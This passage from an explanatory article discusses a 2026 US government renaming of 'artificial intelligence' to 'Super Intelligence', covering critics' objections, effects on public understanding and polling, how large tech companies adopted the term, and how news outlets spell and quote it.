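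The critics are right about what the words mean. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that "super intelligence" implies going beyond human intelligence, not merely simulating it. The Title 15 definition doesn't require a system to exceed human intelligence, so a spam filter qualifies. Anyone who learns the name without the definition will expect too much of most of the systems it covers, and *Compliance Week* has already taken the name to mean advanced AI.

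Overestimating a system can affect what people do. If a state benefits office copied the federal wording, it might tell a claimant that a Super Intelligence had reviewed her case, even if the software were only a small model that matches forms to past decisions. She might be slower to appeal because she thinks the system is cleverer than any lawyer, or quicker because the idea alarms her. The call-center results suggest that the name could change her view of the decision, but they aren't a safe basis for predicting in which direction.

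The other complaint concerns warnings about superintelligence. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis notes that this older technical term already divides people. Technology optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful machines to bring great prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a machine far beyond human intelligence could cause human extinction unless its makers first work out how to control it. Blazakis argues that Trump has entered this debate by adopting its central term.

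A poll taken well before the renaming shows how the new use could muddle public debate. YouGov asked 1,118 American voters about superintelligence for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* gives the headline result, but the question it quotes was whether regulation should aim at "delaying super intelligence", a milder goal than preventing it. The magazine used the same two words that the president later chose.

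If a pollster repeated that question today, some respondents would think of a machine that outsmarts everyone and others of the chatbot on their phones. Someone who fears the first and likes the second could answer either way without having changed their mind. If support for regulation then fell from 63 percent to 45, nobody could tell whether Americans had become less worried or were reading the question differently. Any poll about the bill to ban superintelligence would have the same problem. Pollsters can avoid it by describing the machine instead of naming it.

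Critics make two opposing predictions. If "super" frightens people, as Dubé expects, the name should make them more receptive to warnings. But people should become less receptive if calling every chatbot a Super Intelligence makes the words seem ordinary. A pollster could test this cheaply by describing the same system to everyone in a sample, calling it "artificial intelligence" in a randomly chosen half of the interviews and "Super Intelligence" in the rest. Any difference in alarm, trust or support for regulation could then be attributed to the name.

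### What companies call it

The naming order doesn't apply to companies, but some of the largest have adopted the term, at least in part. The table draws on Lawler, Hendrix and 문 (2026), *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (roughly, "SI instead of AI: US big tech changes its terms under pressure from Trump"), a report on the South Korean news site iNews24 about third-quarter results.

| Company | Use of the new name | Use of the old name |
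|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Third-quarter report; Elon Musk said he would rename the SpaceXAI unit SpaceXSI | The unit's existing name |
| Tesla | Musk, on the earnings call | Musk, in the same sentence |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, on the earnings call | |
| Microsoft | Eight times in a letter to shareholders | Earnings presentation |
| Nvidia | Huang called data centers "super intelligence factories" | Huang, by accident, at the White House |
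| Amazon and Alphabet | | Earnings presentations |

Companies seem to choose the term to suit the audience. Microsoft's two documents about the same quarter are the best example. Some AI companies told Lawler that they would say "SI" to the president and federal agencies, and others doubted that the term would spread beyond those settings. A Washington lobbyist gave AFP a similar forecast and said that insisting on "AI" wasn't a fight worth picking. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, calls the term a litmus test of loyalty to Trump, and thinks executives have little choice because a quarrel with the White House could hurt their shareholders. This is an interpretation of their motives, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that they suddenly came to prefer the new term.

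Executives who say "SI" don't always mean what the government means. Zuckerberg described personalised SI for everyone as a goal, though the software that picks posts for Facebook users is almost certainly SI already under the Title 15 definition. Meta had been using "superintelligence" as a brand before then, so his remark may reflect his own marketing as much as Trump's. Musk told investors that Tesla's humanoid robot wasn't yet using any advanced "AI or SI", which makes little sense if the two terms mean the same thing. Both men used the term for a powerful future technology, which is close to its old technical sense.

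### What newspapers print

News organisations have largely had to choose between repeating an official name and explaining it. AFP and Axios used "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their own sentences and put "super intelligence" in quotation marks. *The Week* avoided the choice in the headline of Schwartz (2026), *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, by writing "digital intelligence". The Associated Press's rule for the Gulf was to keep the old name and acknowledge the new one. The same rule would work here, and it would tell readers what officials mean when they use the new name.

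Spelling causes more confusion than the choice of term. Reporters tend to drop the capitals that help mark the official name, as AFP and Axios did, and some also drop the space. Bloomberg's title for the clip of Huang's interview has him defending "superintelligence", one word, as a term for AI. A reader who knew only the older meaning could think Huang was defending the creation of machines that outthink everybody, when he was defending the president's choice of name.
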